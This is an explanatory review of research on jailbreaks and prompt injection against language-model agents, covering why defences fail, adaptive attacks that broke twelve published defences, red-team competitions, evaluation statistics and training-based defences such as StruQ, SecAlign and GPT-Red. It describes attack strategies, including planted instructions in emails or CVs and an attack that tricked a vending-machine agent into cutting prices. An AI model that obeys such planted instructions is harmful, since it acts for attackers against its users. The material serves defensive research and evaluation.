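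### Why language models may be harder to protect

*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr, 2026) argues that research on language models could repeat the history of research on images and achieve even less. The paper discusses six research areas, including jailbreaks and prompt injections, and argues that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. The four researchers first made the argument in 2025 and presented a revised version in 2026 at ICML, another leading machine learning conference.

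"Harmful" has no formal definition. A tester can compare a classifier's answer with a stored label, but nobody can write a function that returns 1 whenever a text gives usable instructions for a bomb and 0 otherwise. People who aren't experts also struggle to tell whether such instructions would work. Early studies searched responses for set phrases. Most now use another language model as a judge, which leaves that model to decide what counts as harmful. Some attacks counted as successes are also meaningless, such as getting a model to repeat harmful text that the user supplied.

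This part of the argument is weaker for prompt injection. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker often has a clear goal, such as getting an agent to send an email, and a tester who planted the instruction can check whether the agent sent it.

Language models are harder to defend than image classifiers because there is no limit on the inputs an attacker can use. Research on image attacks had to limit how much a picture could be changed, because a large enough change would alter the correct label. A ban on bomb instructions applies whatever the user types, so attackers don't have to stay close to an original prompt and can use role play, long conversations or strings of gibberish. The better image defences relied on mathematics that requires a limit. They include certified defences, which come with a proof that no change within the limit alters the answer. Without a limit, defenders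 can only train on the attacks they know about or add filters whose strength nobody can calculate.

The number of possible inputs matters less than whether an attacker can tell where to look. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, each of which can take up to 17 values within the bound, so it has up to about 10^3780 altered versions. A prompt of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^5000 possibilities. Neither set can be searched exhaustively. The gradient shows an attacker which altered pictures to try, but it is a poor guide to text because a word can't move 3% of the way towards another word. GCG, the automated method from 2023, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise a 20-token ending (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025), but skilled people routinely did better by trial and error.

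This is bad for defenders too, because they need strong attacks to test what they build. When an audience member suggested that text might be easier to defend than images, Carlini agreed that it might, since a prompt of perhaps a thousand words gives an attacker far fewer values to change than a picture with a million. But he worried that nobody would be able to tell. He said he could check an image defence in two days, and he doubted that anyone knew how to do the same for a language model.

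Evaluation is harder partly because closed systems change without notice. If an attack works in March and fails in June, an outside researcher can't tell whether the developer retrained the model, added a filter or blocked that one prompt. Another team can't go back and test the March version either.

Using models as judges makes this worse. A defence whose filter resembles the judge can get a nearly perfect score because the filter and the judge miss the same harmful responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also concludes that such judges do not measure adversarial robustness reliably.

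### Replies to the argument

Rando and colleagues consider several replies, one of which is that the work looks harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to the real one. This reply has some merit. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most papers on image defences studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match, for instance, can evade automatic detection by cropping the video or filming a television screen. Viewers will tolerate the worse picture, so the attacker has no reason to make only invisible changes.

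Studying more realistic attacks makes the research more relevant, but it doesn't make any system more robust in the worst case. Resisting small changes to an input was a minimum requirement, since an attacker with more freedom can also make small changes. If researchers could not meet that requirement, which they could measure precisely, it's hard to see why they would do better against attackers who aren't limited to small changes.

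Another reply is that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than image errors. The label "guacamole" is right for some images and wrong for others, whereas a chatbot could refuse to give instructions for explosives in every context. But to guarantee that refusal, a defence must hold against every possible attack. A user can break a forbidden request into questions that each look harmless and then combine the answers. Some researchers instead try to detect the unwanted behaviour in the model's internal activity. Similar detectors for adversarial images looked promising until people designed attacks against them, and Rando and colleagues cite work that has already defeated some of the language-model versions. The reply also does little for prompt injection, because an email assistant has to send email, so its developers can't forbid that action in every context.

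A more practical reply is that layers of imperfect defences may be enough. If two filters each miss one attack in 100 and their misses are unrelated, only one in 10,000 gets past both. That is a good result against typical attacks, and Rando and colleagues agree that layered systems have clearly protected users. But an adaptive attacker looks for inputs that both filters miss. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested combinations of image defences against attacks designed for them and found the combinations not much stronger than their individual parts.

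That result concerns defences that all try to recognise bad inputs. Layering is more convincing when at least one layer is a system-level defence, which doesn't depend on a model's judgement. But complicated and secretive systems are still hard for outsiders to test, as Rando and colleagues also object.

### Has the warning held?

The last reply is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be generally true, but they think it mostly reflects average-case progress and that worst-case robustness has barely improved. Evidence published since the first version of their paper mostly supports them. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported breaking twelve defences, most of which were originally said to have attack success rates near zero. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (April 2026) still describes current models as vulnerable to jailbreaks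 and says that red teaming regularly misses failures before release.

The results from Kurakin and colleagues also show the gap between average and worst case. An attacker that could adapt did far better than replayed attacks from a public competition, although the scenarios also differed. Even the adaptive attacker's results are only a lower bound on the worst case, since a stronger attacker might do better.

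The research appears to have made some progress. An attacker that could adapt to each model succeeded about a third less often against Gemini Flash 3.8 than against version 3.6. This is better evidence of progress than a falling success rate on old prompts, but it doesn't establish that worst-case robustness improved, because both results depend on that attacker's skill.

These tests also weaken one of the paper's premises. Rando and colleagues argued that defenders could not automatically search for strong attacks and had to rely on human ingenuity. Language models that attack other models now do at least some of that searching, so developers may be able to measure their defences better than Rando and colleagues feared. Outside researchers have gained less, because few of them have the same access to the models.

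## How should a defence be tested?

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of old attacks. The test takes few resources and anyone can repeat it, but a defence that blocks every attack on the list can still be easy to break.

### Why old attacks overstate security

For agents, the list usually comes from AgentDojo, the 2024 benchmark that leading models had saturated by mid-2025. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes how it works. Debenedetti and Tramèr also helped create the benchmark. AgentDojo simulates an office suite, a bank, a travel booking service and the chat program Slack. Each of its more than 900 tests combines a user's task, such as summarising unread emails, with an attacker's goal, such as sending the user's calendar to an outside server. The software inserts the attacker's text where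 a stranger's words would appear, such as the body of an email, and runs the agent. It then checks the simulated bank or mailbox to see whether the money moved or the message went out.

The simulated world is still useful, and several later studies reuse it, but the attacks that came with it are outdated. The standard attack is a hand-written template that the software fills in with the attacker's goal. When Nasr and colleagues ran it on agents with no defence, it succeeded in 30% of scenarios with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and in none with OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. An automated attack that adapted to GPT-5 Mini succeeded in 75%. Testing a defence on GPT-5 Mini with the old template could therefore have shown an attack success rate of zero even if the defence did nothing.

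Developers tend to build defences from known attacks, by training on them or tuning a prompt against them. If the test contains similar attacks, the defence may score well only because it recognises their style. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

### Twelve defences, tested again

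Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested ten defences against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. For each defence, they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. Most were automated searches, in which a language model proposed attacks and revised them after seeing the results. For some defences, they also trained the attacking model on its own successes. More than 500 people attacked several of these defences in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

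The rates below are shares of test cases in which an automated attack eventually succeeded, except for Data Sentinel.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Result of the adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
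| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | MELON | 95% |
| | Data Sentinel | The model did the attacker's task instead of the user's, with over 80% accuracy |

By contrast, AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and a reported 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions. PIGuard resisted attacks best among the filters, but it reduced the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

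MELON shows that a defence can be much weaker against attackers who know how it works. The automated search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about the defence and in 95% when given the published paper and code. Security researchers normally assume that attackers know how a defence works, because designs leak and, in this case, anyone can read the paper.

The headline figures also depend on the model behind the defence. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence, 69% against Prompt Sandwiching and 47% against Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues concluded that prompt-based defences added no robustness, which fits the other models they tested but not the result for Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini. Chance alone is unlikely to produce such a large drop in 80 scenarios, although the search's results varied a lot from run to run. The researchers expected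 that a bigger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

As a group, people did better than the automated search in late 2025. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. This comparison favours people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two, so a skilled individual was roughly as good as the search.

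### A generous attacker

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken at all and did not try to measure how much effort that would take. Their search had up to 800 attempts per scenario. Against filters, it also had access to the filter's confidence that each text was malicious, which a stranger sending an email would not have. An attacker with one chance and no feedback would do much worse.

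The large budget mattered less than it might seem, at least for the weaker models. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, the search typically needed only 14 attempts to succeed. The longest median was 110, for GPT-5 Mini with MELON. Nasr and colleagues also argue that a defence offers little security if it can be broken in a day on rented computers. Encryption, by comparison, relies on calculations that no existing computer could finish.

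The twelve results can't be used to rank the defences. The researchers followed each defence's original test where they could, so "success" meant making a model print a set phrase in one case and making an agent call a particular tool in another. For example, RPO's 98% and PIGuard's 71% come from different tasks, attacks and definitions of harm.

Nasr and colleagues recommend that people who propose a defence first try to break it by hand, since they know its weak points better than anyone. They should then release it in a form that others can easily attack. Red teamers should know every detail of the defence they face. Such a test can prove that a defence is broken, but if a serious attempt fails, it shows only that nobody has broken the defence yet.

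### A cheaper attacker

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave their automated attacker much less information. It did not know which defence it faced or what the user would ask for, and saw only how often each planted text succeeded. It had six rounds to improve the text. They tested ten defences with five models on 389 combinations of user task and attacker goal from AgentDojo. Of the ten, the system-level defences mostly held up better than filters.

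Even this modest attacker got past filters more often than static attacks did. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, PIGuard stopped every static attack, but adaptive attacks succeeded in 28% of cases. Against DataFilter, another filter, the success rate rose from 13% for static attacks to 33% for adaptive ones. The increases were smaller with newer models. Adaptive attacks against PIGuard succeeded in 4.6% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

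With PIGuard in place, attacks thus succeeded in 71%, 28% or less than 1% of cases, depending on the attacker and the model, so none of these figures measures PIGuard alone. The filter could add little protection to Claude Haiku 4.5 in this test, because adaptive attacks succeeded in only 1.8% of cases with no defence. A developer should therefore also report the result for the same model without the defence, as Ma and colleagues do.

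Some of Ma and colleagues' adaptive scores are lower than their static ones. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the old template succeeded in 59% of cases and the adaptive attack in 52%, because the adaptive score counted only newly written attacks and the attacker could not reuse an old one. A real attacker would keep whichever worked better, so the higher figure is the better estimate of the risk. Ma and colleagues report single runs without error margins, so they draw conclusions only from large differences.

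The score also depends on the choice of user tasks. With GPT-4o-mini and PIGuard, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17% of cases where the user spelled out the whole request, but in 54% of cases where the user let a document determine the action, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. The 54% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 24 cases, built on four user tasks. These cases make up just 6% of the total, so if real users often delegate this much, as Ma and colleagues believe, the overall score makes PIGuard look safer than it is.

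### What a competition can measure

Automated attackers may all miss the same weakness, which is one reason to test with human attackers as well. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a competition in the Gray Swan Arena in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, participants usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave any sign of it out of its final reply to the user. They succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model.

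The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These low figures are hard to interpret because beginners' attempts count as much as experts', and participants could see the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They succeeded in 3.2% of all attempts but in 12.8% of submissions. A developer can't tell from either rate how many of the scenarios a determined attacker would eventually break.

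The competition compared models more fairly. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order, and most models each faced between 130 and 160 attackers. But a few skilled people strongly influenced the results, and the organisers turned off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models. Participants also knew more than a real attacker would, because they could read the conversation up to the point where their text appeared and knew which action they had to trigger.

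An open competition is a poor way to compare the same model with and without a defence. In one scenario of the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, 9.3% of attempts succeeded against an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Flash agent, and 23.8% succeeded when the PromptGuard filter was added. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably arose because different people took on the two challenges, or because the same people had better attacks by the time they tried the protected one.

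### Stronger attacking models

By autumn 2026, the attacks from the Gray Swan Arena had almost stopped working on the newest models. But when Kurakin and colleagues tested models in 100 artificial scenarios with harmless goals, they found weaknesses in every model. They had switched off the Gemini models' outer defences, so their results apply only to the models themselves.

The table gives resistance rates against a weaker and a stronger attacking model. A resistance rate is the share of scenarios in which no attempt succeeded.

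| Target model | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, up to 320 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 1% | 1% |

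A developer who tested Gemini 3.8 Flash only with the weaker attacker would conclude that it resisted in about three scenarios out of four. Against the stronger attacker, which had roughly twice as many attempts, it resisted in one out of ten. Small differences in the table mean little, because 100 scenarios leave a wide margin of error. A resistance rate of 34%, for example, is compatible with a true rate between about 25% and 44%.

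When the stronger attacker could reuse what had worked in earlier scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance at 150 attempts fell from 35% to 5%. Real attackers share what works, so tests that make the attacker start from scratch each time may overstate a defence's strength.

Hofer and colleagues also found that the attacking model matters. They looked for single attacks that would work across many tasks, and tested them on GPT-5. Attacks written by GPT-5 Mini succeeded in 0.4% of runs and those written by GPT-5 in 4.7%. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that good attackers are also good at hacking in general. This is plausible, but their evidence depends heavily on one model. Gemini 4 Argon scored 87% on a separate hacking benchmark and was clearly the best attacker. Four other models scored between 22% and 54%, and all were nearly useless against Argon.

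In a small comparison, Kurakin and colleagues left the outer defences on and used GLM-5.3 to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with 25 attempts at each. The attacks succeeded in six scenarios. With the outer defences off, GLM-5.3 had succeeded against the same model in about 89% of the artificial scenarios, with 150 attempts at each. The outer defences may explain much of this gap, but the test without them also had harmless goals and allowed six times as many attempts. Running the 100 artificial scenarios with the defences on would have been useful.

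### The attacker's goal

A tester who adapts the wording of an attack may still aim for the same few outcomes. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, tested attacks that aim for something close to what the user asked for. If a user asks for an announcement of a workshop that starts at 10 a.m., a typical test would plant an instruction to drop the announcement and print an unrelated phrase. Gong and colleagues would instead try to get an announcement that is correct except for the starting time.

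They tested seven models with three attempts per test case and did not adapt the attacks to any model. All seven were more vulnerable to these subtle changes than to the usual goals. The rate for Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers trained to resist prompt injection, was 3.2% with the usual goals and 36.7% when the attacker wanted a plausible but incorrect answer. The models' ranking also changed with the kind of goal, so a buyer could choose a different model depending on which test they read.

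Kurakin and colleagues instead tested attacks with goals unrelated to the user's task, and also found weaknesses that earlier tests had missed. It isn't clear which type of goal is generally easiest for an attacker, and a tester who tries only one type will probably not find out.

### How many attempts are enough?

To work out the risk from repeated attempts, suppose that each has a probability p of success and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. The probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. For a 1% chance and 100 attempts, the probability of at least one success is

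$$1-(1-p)^n = 1-0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

The lowest and highest rates from the Gray Swan Arena would work out as follows.

| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% |

A developer may also see no successes at all and want to know how reassuring that is. Suppose that 300 independent trials all fail. If the true success rate were 1%, this would still happen about 5% of the time, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. More exactly, the upper limit solves

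$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.01$$

If an attack fails in all n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 3/n. Supporting a claim that attacks succeed less than 0.1% of the time would therefore take about 3,000 failed trials, and 80 scenarios without a success leave room for a rate of nearly 4%.

This calculation accounts for luck, but its result applies only to the attacker tested. Gemini 3.8 Flash never broke Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios, so by the same rule its true success rate within 150 attempts was probably below 3%. With Argon itself as the attacker, the success rate was 13%.

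Repeated attacks are often not independent, either. If a model always responds to a given text in the same way, sending that text 100 times is no better than sending it once. Some scenarios are also much harder than others, so successes cluster in the easier ones. Hofer and colleagues prepared four attacks on GPT-5 for each of 80 combinations of task and goal, and ran each attack six times. When they tailored the attacks to the combination, 4.5% of runs succeeded. If all 24 runs had been independent and equally likely to succeed, about two thirds of the combinations would have had at least one success, but only about 14% did. Attacks written to work across many tasks succeeded in nearly the same share of runs, 4.7%, but succeeded at least once in 30% of combinations.

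An attacker who learns from failure departs from independence in the opposite direction, because later attempts are better than earlier ones. Argon, attacking itself, broke 13 of 100 scenarios within 150 attempts and 34 within 320. At a steady rate, it would have broken about 26 within 320. With only 100 scenarios, chance could explain the difference, but it is consistent with an attacker that improves. In a real product, the developer might notice the failed attempts and block the sender, which would lower the risk.

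When every attack in a test fails, the evidence for the defence is weaker than it looks if the trials are related. If a tester writes ten attacks and makes 30 slightly different copies of each, the 300 trials may provide little more evidence than ten independent ones. Ten failures in ten independent trials are compatible with a true attack success rate of about 26%.

### Who decides whether an attack succeeded?

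Hofer and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini as a judge by comparing its verdicts with AgentDojo's mechanical checks. The judge never missed a successful attack, but it counted many failed attacks as successes. Their figures imply that it marked about 20% of attacks on GPT-5 as successful when only about 6% were, and about 98% of attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, when about 51% were. The researchers built this judge to guide the search by rewarding partial progress, and they used the mechanical checks for their published success rates. A study that relied on the judge alone would have greatly overstated both models' vulnerability.

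An automated attacker can also learn to satisfy the scoring rule without doing real harm. While testing StruQ, Nasr and colleagues found that their attacker raised its score by repeating a string many times, because language models tend to copy repeated text, so they checked all successful attacks by hand. That removes false successes but doesn't find real ones that the scoring missed, so it would make sense to check a sample of the failures too.

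Mechanical checks can also be wrong. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, AgentDojo's checks sometimes gave the wrong result, and human judges had to settle appeals. Kurakin and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent used the tool and almost exactly the values the attacker intended. An agent that recorded a false blood pressure reading, but with one number different from the attacker's, would have passed the test even though the user's medical record would still be false.

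In 32 of its 41 scenarios, the Gray Swan Arena used software to check the action and a model to score the final reply from 0 to 10 on each criterion, with a pass mark of 7. Two scenarios relied on the model's score alone. Dziemian and colleagues based the pass mark on experience in earlier competitions and did not adjust it to the new data.

Testers also need to check that the attacker model is producing real attacks, because a defence can look stronger than it is when the model refuses to attack. Developers train most commercial models to refuse harmful requests, and a request to write a prompt injection can look like one. When Hofer and colleagues first used GPT-5 Mini as an attacker, 37% of its final attacks were empty, and other outputs contained a warning that the text was malicious. Changes to the attacker's instructions and scoring reduced the empty attacks to 2%, though many refusals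 remained.

### Repeating the tests and publishing the attacks

Kurakin and colleagues relied on models that outsiders can't use, and so did Nasr and colleagues, who used a closed attacking model with no safety training for part of their work. The only open adaptive attacker that Kurakin and colleagues could find for comparison, Prompt Siren, succeeded in just two of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash. A university group that relied on Prompt Siren could easily conclude that Gemini was nearly secure.

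AutoDojo is more accessible because Ma and colleagues released the program and a library of finished attacks. Their attacker also worked almost as well when they replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with open-weight DeepSeek models. Against PIGuard with GPT-4o-mini, the success rate fell from 28% to between 25% and 26%. But most of the agents they tested run on commercial models, which their providers can change or withdraw.

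Two papers can both report a score on AgentDojo but have tested different scenarios. Nasr and colleagues left out the banking scenarios because they found them less realistic. Ma and colleagues kept those but left out the office scenarios, because their agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in more than half of the cases.

Full publication would make comparisons easier, but it would also give criminals a tool that adapts to whatever defence they face. Nasr and colleagues acknowledged that others could misuse their methods, but published them because they thought it more dangerous for developers to trust defences that don't work. This argument is strongest where attackers could build the tool themselves and defenders can act on the results, and weaker for products that nobody will repair quickly.

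As a compromise, Dziemian and colleagues released their testing software without most of the attacks. They gave each AI company the successful attacks on its own models, and gave the full collection to government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. Other researchers can ask to have a model tested on the collection. This limits public access to working attacks, but it leaves outsiders dependent on the organisers.

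Finished attacks may be safer to publish than programs that write new ones, if the attacks work only on the model they were written for. Hofer and colleagues used a gradient-based method to produce attacks on Qwen3-4B, and these succeeded less than 2% of the time against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks written by people can work on more models. Dziemian and colleagues found general strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models. They published only 95 attacks, all of which had succeeded against Qwen and failed against every closed model.

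## Can training make a model resist adversarial prompts?

Developers want a model to obey their instructions and to treat an email only as something to read. But the model receives both as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in its design forces it to treat them differently. Training can teach it to do so most of the time, and training methods have improved a good deal since 2024.

### Why databases have a fix and language models don't

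Mixing commands with data is an old mistake. Early payphones signalled that a caller had hung up by sending a 2600 Hz tone down the same line as the conversation. A hobbyist known as Captain Crunch realised he could get free calls by playing the tone into the handset, and a toy whistle from a cereal box happened to produce it. Telephone companies eventually moved the signals to a separate channel. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) tell this story in *StruQ* because databases had the same problem and a similar fix.

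SQL injection works because the database parses the command only after the website has inserted the visitor's text into it. With a parameterised query, a shop's website that looks up orders by name first sends the command with a placeholder for the name, and the database parses it in that form. The website sends the name separately, and the database only compares it with stored names. If a visitor types a command, the database searches for a customer with that text as their name and finds none.

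In December 2025, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explained why this fix has no equivalent in a language model. The author is a technical director at the NCSC. A database handles commands and data in different ways, but a model only ever estimates the probability of the next token from the tokens so far:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_t)$$

The developer's instructions, the role tags and the email itself are all among the x's.

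Leaving a gap for the email wouldn't help, because a model can't summarise a message that has no influence on its output. A database uses the customer's name for one narrow purpose, but in the model, the calculation that lets an email change the content of a summary can also let it change whether the model writes a summary at all.

David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into using its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he expects some risk to remain in a language model however developers train it. This is a good reason not to expect training to guarantee resistance, but developers still have to measure how often a well-trained model fails.

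### Why refusal training is not enough

Once a model can continue text, developers train it further on examples of instructions and good responses, which is called instruction tuning. Chen and colleagues see this stage as a main cause of prompt injection, because it teaches the model to follow instructions wherever they appear in the input. Attacks on models trained with an earlier defence called Jatmo succeeded less than 1% of the time, but Jatmo requires developers to train a separate model for each task.

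Refusal training adds examples in which the user asks for something forbidden and the model declines. This suits jailbreaks, where the developer wants to stop the request itself, but it doesn't carry over well to prompt injection. Suppose a job applicant's CV tells a screening program to give the applicant ten out of ten. A score of ten is harmless in itself, so learning to refuse harmful requests doesn't teach the model to ignore the instruction.

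Refusing would also leave the CV unscored, so training against prompt injection has to teach the model to ignore one part of a text while using the rest.

### Teaching a model where the data begins

StruQ, built by Chen and colleagues, tries to give a language model something like a parameterised query. The application supplies the developer's instruction and the outside data separately, and ordinary software puts them into a fixed format with reserved markers between them. The software also deletes any copies of those markers from the data so that an attacker can't forge the boundary.

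Software enforces the boundary between instruction and data in the text, but only training can teach the model what the markers mean. Chen and colleagues trained a model that had not yet had instruction tuning on two kinds of example. In ordinary examples, the instruction comes before the boundary and the model learns to carry it out. In the others, the data also contains an instruction, and the correct response ignores it.

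With StruQ, every hand-written attack that Chen and colleagues tested succeeded less than 2% of the time. Automated attacks succeeded more often, with StruQ lowering the success rate on a Llama model from 97% to 9% for TAP, but only from 97% to 58% for the gradient-based GCG. The training examples included neither attack, so the model had learned to resist more than the attacks it was trained on, though Chen and colleagues acknowledged that StruQ was not yet secure.

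The instruction hierarchy, which OpenAI researchers published in 2024, extends the same idea from two levels to several. OpenAI used it in GPT-4o mini and later in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on AgentDojo against five static attacks, which succeeded in 47% of cases on average. There is no version of the model without the hierarchy, so we can't tell from this result how much worse it would have done without it.

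*SecAlign* (2024) describes a different kind of training, which also shows the model what it should not have written. Software takes an ordinary example, such as a request for a computer program with a description of what the program should do, and appends an unrelated question to the description. The preferred response is the program, and the rejected response answers the question. Nobody has to label anything, because the software already knows which instruction it planted. The method used to train the model, direct preference optimisation, minimises

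$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where x is the input with the planted question, y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. The model being trained gives a response the probability π, and the original model gives it π_0. The function σ squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the original. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely than it was in the original model and the rejected response becomes less likely.

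This worked much better than StruQ on the attacks available at the time. *May I have your Attention?* (2025), a paper on breaking such defences, notes that SecAlign had cut even GCG's success rate to about zero. But 90% of SecAlign's training examples simply append the planted instruction, and the rest put a fake response before it to make the original task look finished. Nasr and colleagues later used adaptive attacks to break defences including SecAlign's successor, Meta-SecAlign.

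### Training against an automated attacker

A developer can instead train the model on attacks that work against its current version, as in the adversarial training that held up best for image classifiers. Such attacks are harder to generate for language models. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a planted instruction can ask for anything the user didn't want, even a reply in another language, so no single program can judge every attack. Its solution was to generate the scoring rules automatically, along with the attacks.

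OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes the largest published effort of this kind. OpenAI trained the GPT-Red model only to attack other models, using about as much computing power as some of its largest runs for refining a finished model. In each practice scenario, GPT-Red controls one part of what the defending model reads, such as an email, part of a file or a banner on a web page. GPT-Red gets a reward when the attack works, and the defending models get one for resisting it and completing their original task. Both sides train at the same time, so an attack stops earning rewards once the defenders learn to resist it.

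GPT-Red became a strong attacker. OpenAI ran it on a copy of the scenarios from the Gray Swan Arena, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. It also attacked an AI agent that managed a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

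OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of that model. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. An early version of GPT-Red had found a type of attack whose success rate against GPT-5.1 reached at least 95%. That type of attack now works less than 10% of the time. OpenAI says the training didn't make the model less capable or more likely to refuse legitimate requests.

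These are large improvements, but all the figures come from OpenAI, and outsiders can't repeat the tests because the company keeps GPT-Red private. The 0.05% is also an average over attempts by GPT-Red, whose methods GPT-5.6 had trained against. GPT-Red's own training had ended by then, so a new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might do better. OpenAI plans to build stronger attackers.

### More attacks or more kinds of attack?

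An automated attacker can produce thousands of successful attacks for a developer to train a model on. He et al. tested whether training on a larger collection makes a model more robust. They used two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer succeeded at least once in 33% of the tasks and collected 4,282 attacks. PISmith succeeded at least once in 69% and collected 7,132.

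The researchers then trained copies of the model on each collection in two ways. In imitation training, the model learned to take the same actions with the planted text present as it had taken without it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempted each task and earned a reward only if it finished the user's task and didn't do the attacker's. The researchers did the same with Llama-3.1-8B, another open-weight model.

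He and colleagues tested each trained model on 40 AgentDojo tasks, using three attacks not used in its training. The table shows the number of tasks in which the most successful of the three attacks hijacked the agent. The last column is for a third attacker, PIPETTE-Red, which they built themselves.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
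| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

In three of the four rows, the model trained on PISmith's larger collection did worse. The gap in the first row is striking, at 19 against 11. If the two collections were equally good and the results were separate samples, a gap at least this large would still arise about one time in ten. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warned that the test was small, and also tough because the researchers had picked tasks in which simple attacks already worked on an undefended Qwen3-4B.

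The Llama rows provide little evidence about the effect of collection size, because PISmith's collection for that model was only 7% larger (1,783 attacks against 1,671). For Qwen, the difference in size was large, but the two training methods gave opposite results. The evidence that a bigger collection can make a model worse therefore comes mostly from one comparison. The safer conclusion is that thousands of extra attacks didn't reliably help.

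He and colleagues think the extra attacks were mostly copies of the same few tricks. Once an attacker rewarded for each success finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, the reward doesn't encourage it to find another. RL-Hammer and PISmith both encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had already reported that their attacker could satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that most earlier prompt injection attackers were designed to succeed, without an explicit goal of variety.

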